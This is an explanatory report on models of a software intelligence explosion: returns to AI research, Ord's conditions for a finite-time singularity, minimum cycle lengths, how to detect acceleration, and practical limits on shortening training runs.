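### How long until the equation reaches infinity?

When r stays above 1, the equation gives infinite efficiency after a finite time. Let D be the time one doubling would take at the starting pace. After x doublings, progress is 2^(x/N) times as fast as at the start, so a further small step of dx doublings takes D × 2^(−x/N) × dx. Adding up all the steps, from x = 0 to infinity, gives the total time:

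time to infinity = N × D ÷ ln 2

The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. With N = 5 and D = 1 month, the answer is 7.2 months. (If D means the actual length of the first full doubling, during which the pace is already rising, it is 7.7 months.)

Ord treats the prediction of infinite efficiency as a sign that some other limit must take over before then. The formula is still useful because the early doublings take most of the time. In this example, the first five take 3.6 months, exactly half the total. The next table compares this example with two other cases that start at the same pace of one doubling a month.

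| Course of progress | 6 orders of magnitude | 10 orders of magnitude | 16 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating (N = 5) | 6.8 months | 7.1 months | 7.2 months |
| Steady (r = 1) | 20 months | 33 months | 53 months |
| Slowing (r = 0.7, λ = 1) | about 100 years | about 5,400 years | about 2 million years |

If progress keeps accelerating, the distance to superintelligence hardly affects when it arrives. Davidson and Houlden's range for that distance spans ten orders of magnitude, but this changes the date by less than two weeks. If progress slows, the same range stretches the time needed from a century to millions of years. Even then, efficiency would rise about thirtyfold in the first year, before the slowdown became severe.

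The accelerating case becomes hard to believe towards the end. After ten orders of magnitude, efficiency would be doubling about every seven hours, which is impossible if a laboratory has to train a new model each time. The result also depends heavily on N. Davidson and Houlden give 5 as a rough median, but the median parameter values in their main model imply an N of 20, which would lengthen the 7 months to 29.

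### Estimates from the history of AI

Since so much depends on whether r is above 1, researchers have tried to estimate it from past progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compared improvements in efficiency with the growth of research effort in three fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It used the number of papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications, as a proxy for research effort.

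The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. If the method is sound, there is a 90 per cent chance that r for language models lies between 1.07 and 3.21. The 90 per cent intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would slow down.

The data behind these figures are limited. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume steady progress. The paper counts also miss ideas from other fields. For example, many language models use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network, and that idea owes much to computer vision. If the research they missed grew more slowly than the research they counted, the true r is higher than their estimate.

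Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by the inputs of one company, OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold a year, while the algorithmic efficiency of language models rose about threefold a year. They give compute two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending. With these figures, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

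All these estimates come from a period when researchers' compute grew every year, which it wouldn't in a software intelligence explosion. Using the simplest standard formula for combining labour and compute, Ho and Whitfill conclude that r should then be only a third as large. Even the estimate of 1.9 falls to about 0.6. Other formulas give different results, depending on how well researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by learning more from small experiments.

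Davidson and Houlden show how much such adjustments matter. They start with 1.4, an earlier Epoch AI estimate for computer vision, and double it because more efficient training also makes AI more capable. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training, then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow. They reduce it to 1.7 because past researchers kept getting larger machines, each of which made new easy discoveries possible, and finally to 1.2 because they expect returns to have worsened by 2030.

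Each step has a reason, but most change r by more than the 0.2 gap between the final figure and the threshold. A sceptic who accepted only the steps that lower r would get about 0.6, even before applying the last of them. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6. On this evidence, r could plausibly be above or below 1 after full automation.

### A tenfold acceleration in 17 months

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, averaged over the three fields, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Chan and colleagues calculated that, if these estimates are right, each doubling of efficiency would make progress about 31 per cent faster, so the next doubling would take about 76 per cent as long. After 8.5 doublings, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

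For the first doubling they used 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. They rounded the number of doublings up to nine and added the times together:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

About a year and a half after full automation, AI would therefore advance as much in about five weeks as it does in a year at today's pace. The calculation does not account for shortages of compute and data.

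The 17-month estimate is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace. A laboratory that had just gained millions of AI researchers would probably be faster from the start. But the figure it uses for today's pace is high. A doubling every 4.5 months means roughly a sixfold improvement each year, the top of Epoch AI's range. Using Epoch AI's central estimate of threefold would lengthen the 17 months to about 29.

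The value of λ is a more serious problem. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which would mean they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call estimates above 1 unrealistic. The data are too poor to determine λ and β separately, they say, but they hope the ratio between them is more reliable. The ratio may be enough to judge whether progress would accelerate, but the 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β. If the ratio r stays at 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the same arithmetic gives 23 months when λ is 1 and 37 months when λ is 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use.

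The calculation also covers only a small part of the distance to superintelligence. Nine doublings make AI about 500 times as efficient, which is less than three orders of magnitude. If the same pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite in less than two more months. A forecast of tenfold acceleration is therefore much easier to defend than a forecast of superintelligence two months later, although both come from the same equation.

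### Objections to the models

Some of the progress that the historical estimates attribute to research may have come from increased compute. As Chan and colleagues point out, compute and research grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Some inventions also help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of compute. If progress depended on ever more compute in this way, r would fall once the supply of chips stopped growing.

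Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, so they propose experiments. One experiment would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find. But testing whether a method works at the largest scale takes as much compute as a leading company's training run, so few organisations could run such a test.

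Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1, because software can only improve so far. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to that limit. In the middle case, that is after five or six doublings, when AI is about 50 times as efficient as at the start. Each later doubling takes longer than the one before. If r starts at 1.9, progress accelerates for nearly half the doublings. The straight-line decline is an assumption, and returns could hold up for longer or collapse sooner.

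Another objection is that the equation treats an AI that becomes twice as efficient as if it were two researchers of the same ability. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. This matters because greater numbers can't always make up for lower ability. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world, and Chan and colleagues doubt that any number of mediocre researchers could always do the work of one genius.

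This could make the models too pessimistic. AI researchers could work on becoming more intelligent as well as more efficient, and would presumably choose whichever helped more, so Ord sees the efficiency model as something of a lower bound. But Ho and Whitfill note that a model of intelligence would need a different measure of past progress. Intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, and a slower rate of past improvement would mean a lower r. Another problem is that existing estimates measure how efficiently developers can train AI, while the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently the finished models run.

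Finally, the research equation contains no cycles. In it, efficiency rises smoothly, and every gain immediately increases the number of researchers. The 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation leave room for fewer than six three-month training runs. If improvements reached the AI researchers only through new models, each run would have to raise efficiency about 1.6-fold at the beginning and about a hundredfold once progress was ten times as fast.

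## Must each cycle be shorter than the last?

In the research equation, a 1 per cent gain in AI efficiency instantly makes the AI workforce 1 per cent larger, but real cycles take time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord takes this delay into account. His main result is that AI ability can reach infinity at a definite date (a finite-time singularity) only if the cycles keep getting shorter without any lower limit.

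The feature of the equation that makes it reach infinity, which isn't a realistic forecast, also produces its very short takeoffs. In the accelerating case, the sixteenth order of magnitude of improvement arrived within two weeks of the sixth, because the curve was already close to vertical. If the curve can't become vertical, the distance to superintelligence again affects how long a takeoff lasts.

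After full automation, the research equation has the form:

dA/dt = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

A is ability or efficiency and k is a constant. Ord calls the exponent r, but this report calls it p to avoid confusion with the returns to research effort, λ/β. Both p and λ/β pass 1 when λ equals β, but they otherwise differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, p is 1.2 and λ/β is 1.5.

Growth is exponential when p is exactly 1, but if p is even slightly larger, the smooth equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation for a quantity that starts at 1, with k also set to 1. An exponent of 1.2 gives a singularity after 5 units of time, and an exponent of 1.01 gives one after 100.

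### Growth in steps

Suppose p is 2, A starts at 1 and the unit of time is three months. On the smooth curve, A reaches 2 after six weeks, 10 after less than twelve weeks and infinity after three months.

Now suppose the AI can improve only through three-month training runs, each of which adds A² to A. When the smooth curve reaches infinity, A has only reached 2. It then goes to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million after 15 months and 10 trillion after 18. This is much faster than exponential growth, since the number of digits roughly doubles with every run. But A is always finite, because only a finite number of runs fit into any finite period and each one adds a finite amount.

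Smooth equations can also produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, though only in a narrow range of cases. Moravec found one in which the rate of growth is A × (1 + log A), but squaring the term in brackets brings back the singularity. Ord suggests that the milder formula could apply if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. Such growth would be a lucky coincidence in a smooth equation, but Ord regards it as the default because faster-than-exponential growth never reaches infinity when cycles have a fixed length.

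The smooth equation can become unreliable quite early. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months. If improvements reach the AI researchers only through three-month training runs, that doubling is shorter than a single run, and the equation can't describe it properly.

A later paper, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), reaches the same conclusion using a smooth research equation, without assuming that progress comes in steps. It adds a fixed delay before each improvement enlarges the workforce, and proves that any such delay, however short, prevents a singularity, whatever the returns to research effort.

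Growth can still be extremely fast with a three-month delay. If returns are 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Doubling the logarithm squares A, so at that rate a millionfold improvement would become a trillionfold one in about 6.4 months. Li and colleagues present such figures as illustrations of the model, not as forecasts.

Their proof doesn't cover a system that also has an instantaneous feedback channel. More efficient code for running existing models is nearly such a channel, since a laboratory could use it to run more AI researchers the same day. Ord expects these quick channels to run out of useful changes while the underlying model stays the same. *beliefs and position mid 2026*, a post on LessWrong, makes the related argument that, without new breakthroughs, language models will acquire deep skills only as fast as developers release new models,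 which takes weeks to months. If so, AI could automate the whole process of building its successors and still improve itself fairly slowly.

### Infinitely many cycles in a finite time

If cycles shorten quickly enough, infinitely many can fit into a finite time. Suppose the first cycle takes half a year, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, with cycle n taking 1/2ⁿ years. Each cycle takes half of the time left in the year, so the total never exceeds one year.

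Now suppose cycle n takes 1/n years, so the first takes a year, the second half a year and the third four months. These times also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, because the third and fourth cycles together take more than half a year, as do the fifth to eighth, the ninth to sixteenth, and so on. Ten cycles take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. The number of cycles completed by any date is finite, though it eventually becomes enormous.

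Ord turns this contrast into a theorem. Let Tₙ be the generation time of cycle n and ΔAₙ the amount that the cycle adds to A. Then A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if:

Σ Tₙ is finite, and Σ ΔAₙ grows without bound

He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many parts. It requires that infinitely many cycles finish by some date. The second, the boundlessness condition, requires that the total progress from those cycles exceed any fixed amount. Both are necessary. An occasional cycle may take longer than the one before, as long as the total time stays finite.

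The boundlessness condition is easy to meet, since the additions to A can even shrink, for example from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3. But extra growth can't make up for cycles that shorten too slowly. In Ord's first example, cycle n takes 1/n years, and there is no singularity even though each cycle multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. In his second, cycle n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and there is a singularity even though the cycle adds just 1/n to A.

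Working these cases out in years shows that we can learn little about danger from the theorem. If A starts at 1, the system without a singularity goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after a little over two years it reaches a number with about 620 digits. The system with a singularity reaches only about 70 after fifty years and becomes infinite after about a hundred. Over the next decade, the system without a singularity is therefore far more worrying.

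Researchers studied loops with shrinking cycles long before the current debate. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the work of human computer scientists doubles the computing power a dollar buys every four years. He reasoned that once the field had as much artificial labour as human labour, the next doubling would take only two years. Ord gives a simplified version in which AI does all the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings finish within four years.

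The series soon becomes physically absurd, since the twentieth doubling would have to take about two minutes, including the time to design and make the chips. Solomonoff's own equations allowed for the cost of buying the machines. They reach infinity after roughly four and a half years if a year's spending initially buys as much computing capacity as the entire human computer science community. With a tenth of that spending, they reach it after about 11 years, and with a hundredth, after more than 21. Solomonoff warned that infinities like these usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely within the 11 years.

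The argument doesn't depend on doublings. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) describes a loop in which knowledge makes computers faster and faster computers produce more knowledge. Growth is exponential if speed rises in proportion to knowledge, but there is a singularity if speed rises with the square of knowledge. Moravec finds the same contrast between generations of machines. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n as long as the first and the total time is infinite, but if it is n² times as fast, all the cycles together take only about 1.64 times as long as the first.

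### What happens when cycles can't get any shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero, because each kind of cycle probably needs some minimum amount of time. That minimum depends on training, experiments and outside feedback.

If the first cycle takes 100 days and each later one is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, thirty cycles take about 958 days, and even an infinite number would take only 1,000. If no cycle can be shorter than 30 days, the first twelve are unaffected and take about 718 days. The other eighteen take 30 days each, bringing the total to about 1,258.

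The table compares these cases with cycles that never shorten. In the 77-cycle row, each cycle brings a 35 per cent improvement, which compounds to ten orders of magnitude. With 100-day cycles, that rate matches Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency triples every year.

| Number of cycles | Always 100 days | 10 per cent shorter each time | 10 per cent shorter, minimum 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 days | 651 days | 651 days |
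| 30 | 3,000 days | 958 days | 1,258 days |
| 77 | 7,700 days | 1,000 days | 2,668 days |
| 1,000 | 100,000 days | 1,000 days | 30,358 days |

A minimum cycle length of 30 days adds only ten months to a takeoff of thirty cycles. It lengthens a takeoff of 77 cycles from 2.7 years to 7.3, still much less than the 21 years it would take without any shortening. A takeoff of a thousand cycles would take 83 years instead of less than three. Without a minimum, the number of cycles soon stops mattering, but once cycles reach the minimum, each further one adds 30 days, so the length of the takeoff again depends on how far away superintelligence is and how much each cycle contributes.

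Any minimum cycle length rules out a singularity, but a short enough one would barely delay superintelligence. 77 cycles would take four years if they could shrink to 10 days, and 2.8 years if they could shrink to one day, which is only about three weeks longer than with no minimum. So a proof that cycles can't become infinitely short is not a reason to expect a slow takeoff.

A minimum generation time also suggests that a takeoff would go through distinct phases. Ord describes four, numbered from 0 to 3, on the assumption that each cycle multiplies ability by the same factor:

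- Phase 0: people do the research and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and cycles shorten, so growth is faster than exponential.
- Phase 2: cycles have reached their minimum length and growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
- Phase 3: AI approaches some upper limit and its ability levels off.

In the example with a 30-day minimum and gains of 35 per cent, efficiency triples each year in phase 0. Phase 1 lasts about two years, during which efficiency rises 37-fold. In phase 2 it rises about 39-fold a year. If the upper limit were ten orders of magnitude above the starting point, phase 2 could last roughly five years, or somewhat less if growth slowed on the way to the limit.

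Most of the improvement in this example comes during phase 2, after the acceleration has ended. A forecaster who expected the acceleration itself to produce superintelligence would be wrong about the mechanism and would probably predict too early a date. But it would be a much worse mistake to conclude that the danger had passed once growth stopped accelerating.

This picture depends on each cycle multiplying ability by the same factor. If each cycle added the same amount instead, phase 2 would follow a straight line. If the gains kept growing, AI could continue to accelerate even with cycles of minimum length, as in the example where three-month runs took A past 10 trillion. Improvements could also become so hard to find that the plateau arrived before cycles had become much shorter.

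Ord considers several reasons for a plateau. Intelligence itself may have a limit, but AI could plateau well below it because of the kind of chips it uses, the design of neural networks or a lack of suitable training data. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at quite different levels.

### A dangerous speed-up without a singularity

Ord stresses that his result doesn't make recursive self-improvement safe or ensure a manageable pace. Even if progress became ten times faster and stayed at that rate, governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

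Long cycles also carry a risk, because they might produce no systems of intermediate ability for people outside the laboratory to learn from. In the example with three-month runs, A rises from 42 to 1,806 in a single step. Ord lists this lost chance to learn among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, along with the larger lead that a few months' head start would give one laboratory over its rivals.

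### Would anyone notice in time?

An acceleration can look the same at first whether or not it leads to a singularity. In the example with shrinking cycles, the first twelve cycles are identical with and without the 30-day minimum. Someone who measured everything perfectly for almost two years would see each cycle become 10 per cent shorter, but could not tell from these data whether the trend could continue.

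Rising growth rates don't settle the question either. Ord imagines an AI that improves by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, its ability would grow about 310-fold in a year and about 80-millionfold in two, but it would never reach infinity. Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole future course of growth, so later changes can always reverse what a short period seems to show. Measurements are still some evidence. Ord thinks finding increasing returns should make an explosion seem more likely, and that observers should also look at how returns are changing and how far generation times could still fall.

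Extrapolating from accelerating growth can go badly wrong, even when the trend is long. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data. The curve had a singularity, with the population becoming infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But the growth rate of the world population has been falling since the 1960s.

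Li and colleagues also calculated how much evidence an observer would need, under ideal conditions, to tell whether improvements are arriving at a steady rate or speeding up. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments. The observer sees every one and knows both the normal rate and how sharp any acceleration would be. With Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β and an error rate of 5 per cent, the amount of evidence needed depends mainly on the size of the improvements.

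If each improvement doubles efficiency, the formula implies that an observer needs to see about eight of them to recognise an acceleration. By then roughly nine-tenths of the expected time to the singularity has passed, which leaves about two months. If each improvement adds only 1 per cent, the observer needs to see about 130, but they come so quickly that around ten months remain. Someone inside a laboratory who sees hundreds of small improvements could therefore recognise an acceleration much earlier than an outsider who sees only new models.

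Real observers would do worse than this because they don't know the normal rate exactly and can't easily tell which ideas have really improved the system. If they also can't rule out an arbitrarily slight acceleration, no fixed number of observations is enough.

Whether AI progress is faster than exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace on the Elo scale, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, on which the same progress is exponential. But taking the logarithm doesn't remove a singularity, because when a quantity becomes infinite, its logarithm becomes infinite at the same time.

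Some measures, however, can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose a program that fails once in 100 tasks improves until it never fails. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to infinity, while the success rate rises only from 99 to 100 per cent. Ord sees a similar problem with the time horizon, which the organisation METR uses to measure AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it could still lack other abilities that people have.

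Uncertainty about when growth will slow can also be a reason to collect more data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that nobody knows when obstacles will begin to hold back automated AI research. It recommends studying likely obstacles and tracking how far automation has gone.

More specifically, Ord proposes that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times. He is most interested in the cycles for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and for the later stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

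Such reports would show whether an AI was improving faster because its cycles were getting shorter or because each cycle brought a larger gain, which doubling times alone cannot show. Suppose one laboratory always needs three months per cycle, but its gains rise from twofold to fourfold to sixteenfold. Another doubles its AI's ability in every cycle, but its cycles shrink from three months to six weeks to three weeks. Both would report the same series of doubling times, each half as long as the last. If the patterns continued, the second laboratory's AI would improve without limit within six months, while the first laboratory's would improve eightfold in that time.

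The reports would be comparable only if they specified which kind of cycle they cover and when it starts and ends. They would also be more useful if laboratories broke each cycle into stages. If a cycle fell from 100 days to 50 because every stage became twice as fast, another halving could well be possible. But if the laboratory had cut design work from 60 days to 10 while training still took 40, even instant design would save only 10 more days.

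## How long does it take to train a new model, and can it be shortened?

Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI examined 38 large language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it appeared, and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. On that trend, runs would reach nine months in about May 2027 (the 90 per cent range is August 2025 to September 2029). Epoch AI expects runs longer than nine months not to be worthwhile. The same trend implies that a typical leading run took between four and five months in mid-2025 and would take seven or eight at the end of 2026. No company has confirmed these estimates, but they are well above the three months used in most models of a takeoff.

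The final training run comes at the end of a longer process. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that companies first run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, said that a laboratory wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and expensive run.

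### Why runs last for months

A longer run gets more computation out of the same chips, which usually means a more capable model. But a laboratory that starts early has to use the methods available at the time, and a rival that starts later can overtake it by using better ones.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out where the balance lies. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed budget and wants the best model it can get by a certain date. If it starts L years before that date, it gets L years of computation, using the chips and algorithms available at the start. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, waiting pays whenever L is longer than 1/g, so the best length is:

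L = 1 ÷ g

Epoch AI's 2025 figures show algorithmic efficiency tripling each year and chip performance per dollar growing 1.35-fold. Their natural logarithms sum to about 1.4, so the best length for a training run is the reciprocal, 0.72 years, or 8.6 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts recent growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year, which would shorten the best length to about eight months.

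At the 2025 rates, a lab that trained for two years would finish with less than half the effective computation of a rival that waited sixteen months and then trained for eight. Runs can also be too short. A three-month run ending at the same deadline would get about two-thirds of the effective computation of the best run, and a one-month run would get a little over a quarter.

The calculation leaves out several complications. A laboratory can add new chips during a run, though it may not be able to change its algorithms. When Sevilla and colleagues allowed for this and for growing budgets, using their older growth rates, the best run length was 10.2 months. Uncertainty, hardware failures and renting chips all favour shorter runs. A laboratory that needs only a small part of a cloud company's chips can wait until just before its deadline, then rent many of them for a short run.

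The formula also suggests that if algorithmic efficiency doubled every month during a takeoff, the best length for a training run would fall to about six weeks, from around eight months at today's pace of progress. Any method fixed at the start of a run would soon be out of date, so laboratories would have a commercial reason to shorten their runs as research accelerated.

### What retraining does to a takeoff

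In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson examines whether months of training would prevent such an explosion. He calls it a rough research note and is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Its two analyses give very different answers.

The first assumes that research speeds up gradually. In each of Davidson's cycles, the laboratory first improves its software, then trains a new model with it. His median estimate without the training step is that efficiency has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast, which is an N of 5 in the research equation. If training is included, the laboratory also has to halve its training time.

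A developer can shorten training by giving up one doubling of efficiency. It uses that doubling to train an equally good model with half the computation, which takes half as long on the same chips, rather than to train a better model. Progress then becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The delay is proportionally larger in an extreme scenario where progress would otherwise become twice as fast after a single doubling, because two doublings would then be needed.

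Treating software improvement and training as strictly separate steps probably overstates the delay, since researchers can keep improving software while a model trains. Davidson also expects the software step to take longer than training. When he wrote, training took about three months, but a year or two passed between frontier models.

The second analysis assumes that full automation arrives suddenly. A laboratory has just spent 100 days and 10²⁹ operations training the first AI that can do all AI research. Algorithms are doubling in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as today. Davidson compares two spreadsheet models of what happens next. In one, better algorithms make the AI researchers more productive immediately. In the other, the laboratory uses half its compute for research and half to keep training the AI, whose productivity rises in proportion to its total effective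 training.

Retraining makes little difference to the AI at first, because it adds to 100 days of training that the laboratory has already done. Davidson's table shows total effective training rising 1.6-fold in 60 days, 2.5-fold in 100 and 13-fold in 200. His text gives a hundredfold rise by day 200, which doesn't match the table. Growth then accelerates until Davidson's mathematical model reaches infinity after 16 months, compared with 5 months without retraining.

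The next table shows his results for several values of N, and for a laboratory whose runs take only 30 days when full automation arrives. The starting pace is how long efficiency would take to double if the amount of AI labour stayed the same.

| N | Starting pace | Without retraining | With 100-day runs | With 30-day runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
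| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 months | 10 months | no figure |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The results without retraining are close to N × D ÷ ln 2, where D is the starting pace. Retraining makes the takeoff three to three and a half times as long with 100-day runs, and two to two and a half times as long with 30-day runs. Davidson concludes that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months unless training runs have already become shorter or AI can improve a great deal without retraining. His median estimate for N is 5, which is higher than any value in the table, so his central case would be slower than every case shown there.

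Waiting for training causes only part of the slowdown. In the retraining model, the laboratory also has half as much compute for research, so its cumulative research effort first doubles after about 60 days instead of 30. A laboratory might divide its compute better, for example by using most of it for research at first and training a new model once it had found enough improvements.

The two analyses differ mainly in how long training takes when full automation arrives. In the spreadsheet, software progress is then ten times as fast as today, but a training run still takes about as long as it does now. In the gradual analysis, the laboratory has been shortening its runs all along, so a 100-day run takes only ten days by the time progress is ten times as fast. The results for 30-day runs fall between the two, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

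A slow build-up would give laboratories time to make this adjustment, and the formula for the best run length suggests they would want to. If automation came suddenly, even 100 days could be an underestimate. On Epoch AI's trend, a laboratory surprised in 2027 might be in the middle of an eight-month run. It could restart with better methods, but it would lose the computation already done.

Both analyses let training time shrink towards zero, which is why the progress they model can become infinite. Davidson acknowledges that both analyses depend on splitting training across enough chips, and that retraining could slow a takeoff much more if this proves impossible.

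### How far can training be split across chips?

Training is a long series of small corrections, called steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, which can contain millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training program adjusts the weights so that the model would predict that text better. Chips can share the work within a batch, but each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so it can't begin until that step has finished.

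A laboratory with more chips can train a model in fewer steps by using larger batches, until they reach the critical batch size. Each batch gives an estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights, much as a poll estimates public opinion. A larger batch makes the estimate more accurate, but beyond the critical size, the extra accuracy does little to reduce the number of steps.

An approximate formula for this comes from McCandlish and colleagues, whose work Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) use in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*:

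progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, a training step makes half of the maximum possible progress. A batch ten times as large makes 91 per cent of it, so the laboratory processes ten times as much text per step for less than twice the progress.

Larger training runs can use larger batches, but they may still need more steps. *Power Lines* (2025) cites an earlier result in which the critical batch size rises with the 0.47th power of the amount of training text. At that rate, a run with a hundred times as much text could use batches about nine times as large, but would still need more than eleven times as many steps.

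Some steps are avoidable, however. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off during training. The researchers therefore began with small batches and enlarged them as training went on. Trained this way, a model with a billion weights reached a slightly better result than in its original run, with 43 per cent fewer steps.

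Each remaining step takes some minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph model a network of 100 blocks, in which each step requires 400 matrix multiplications in sequence. Starting a multiplication and passing on the result takes about nine millionths of a second, no matter how many chips share the work, so a step takes at least about 3.6 thousandths of a second.

Their assumptions imply a minimum length for the run in Davidson's spreadsheet. With 10²⁹ operations, a lab would train a model of about 29 trillion weights on 580 trillion tokens. In batches of four million tokens, this would take 144 million steps, which would last at least six days. If better algorithms cut the computation a hundredfold, the minimum would fall only tenfold, to about 14 hours, because the number of steps grows with the square root of the computation.

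Long before a run gets that short, the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data. For a three-month run on Nvidia's H100 chips, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that efficiency starts to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, and that delays make a run larger than about 2 × 10³¹ operations impossible. Both limits grow with the square of the run's length, because a longer run allows more steps and larger models. This rule gives the following approximate limits for shorter runs.

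| Length of run | Largest efficient run (operations) | Largest possible run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| One month | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| One week | 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ |
| One day | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁷ |

The largest training run up to late 2024 used roughly 10²⁶ operations. According to the table, a laboratory could repeat it in a week without losing much efficiency. This would take about 400,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their nominal speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists a data centre with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, so developers could already train a model of that size much faster. Training still takes months because they use the extra chips to train larger models.

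A laboratory in a takeoff couldn't shorten its runs indefinitely in this way. If it used the same chips for a tenth of the time, it would do a tenth of the computation, but the largest run it could do efficiently in that time would be only a hundredth as large. Chips that worked efficiently in a three-month run might therefore spend much of a nine-day run waiting for one another.

These limits are very uncertain. If the critical batch size grows as quickly as the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has reported, a three-month run could remain efficient up to about 3 × 10³³ operations, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this optimistic. Much faster connections between chips, combined with a tenfold cut in delays, would raise the efficient limit to about 5 × 10³¹ operations. Wider networks with fewer layers would also help, because work is easier to split among chips within a layer than across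 successive layers. Automated researchers could look for all of these improvements. The limits could also be lower, because the model leaves out chip failures, which become a serious nuisance with millions of chips.

### Reinforcement learning takes real time

The limits above apply to pre-training, where the text already exists and the model only has to process it. Reinforcement learning has to wait for the model to attempt each task. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe training AI agents in rounds of attempts, updating the weights after each round.

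An engineer who blogs as billxbf reports that some attempts finish in seconds while others take hours, and that two tasks that look the same can differ 10- to 100-fold in completion time. If every attempt has to finish before the update, the slowest one determines how long the round takes. If training needs 1,000 successive updates and the slowest attempt in each round takes an hour, the rounds take six weeks in total, however many chips the laboratory has. If the slowest attempt takes eight hours, they take eleven months.

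Engineers can avoid some of this delay by updating the model before the slowest attempts have finished. For instance, *APRIL* (2025) presents a method that uses partial attempts to reduce the time chips spend idle. But the model then learns partly from attempts by older versions of itself, which can make training unstable if the versions differ too much.

Faster models would shorten training by only a limited amount. According to billxbf, writing text takes up less than half of an attempt, and the rest goes on running tools, starting test environments and reading files. If writing takes 18 minutes of an hour-long attempt, making it ten times as fast still leaves an attempt of about 44 minutes.

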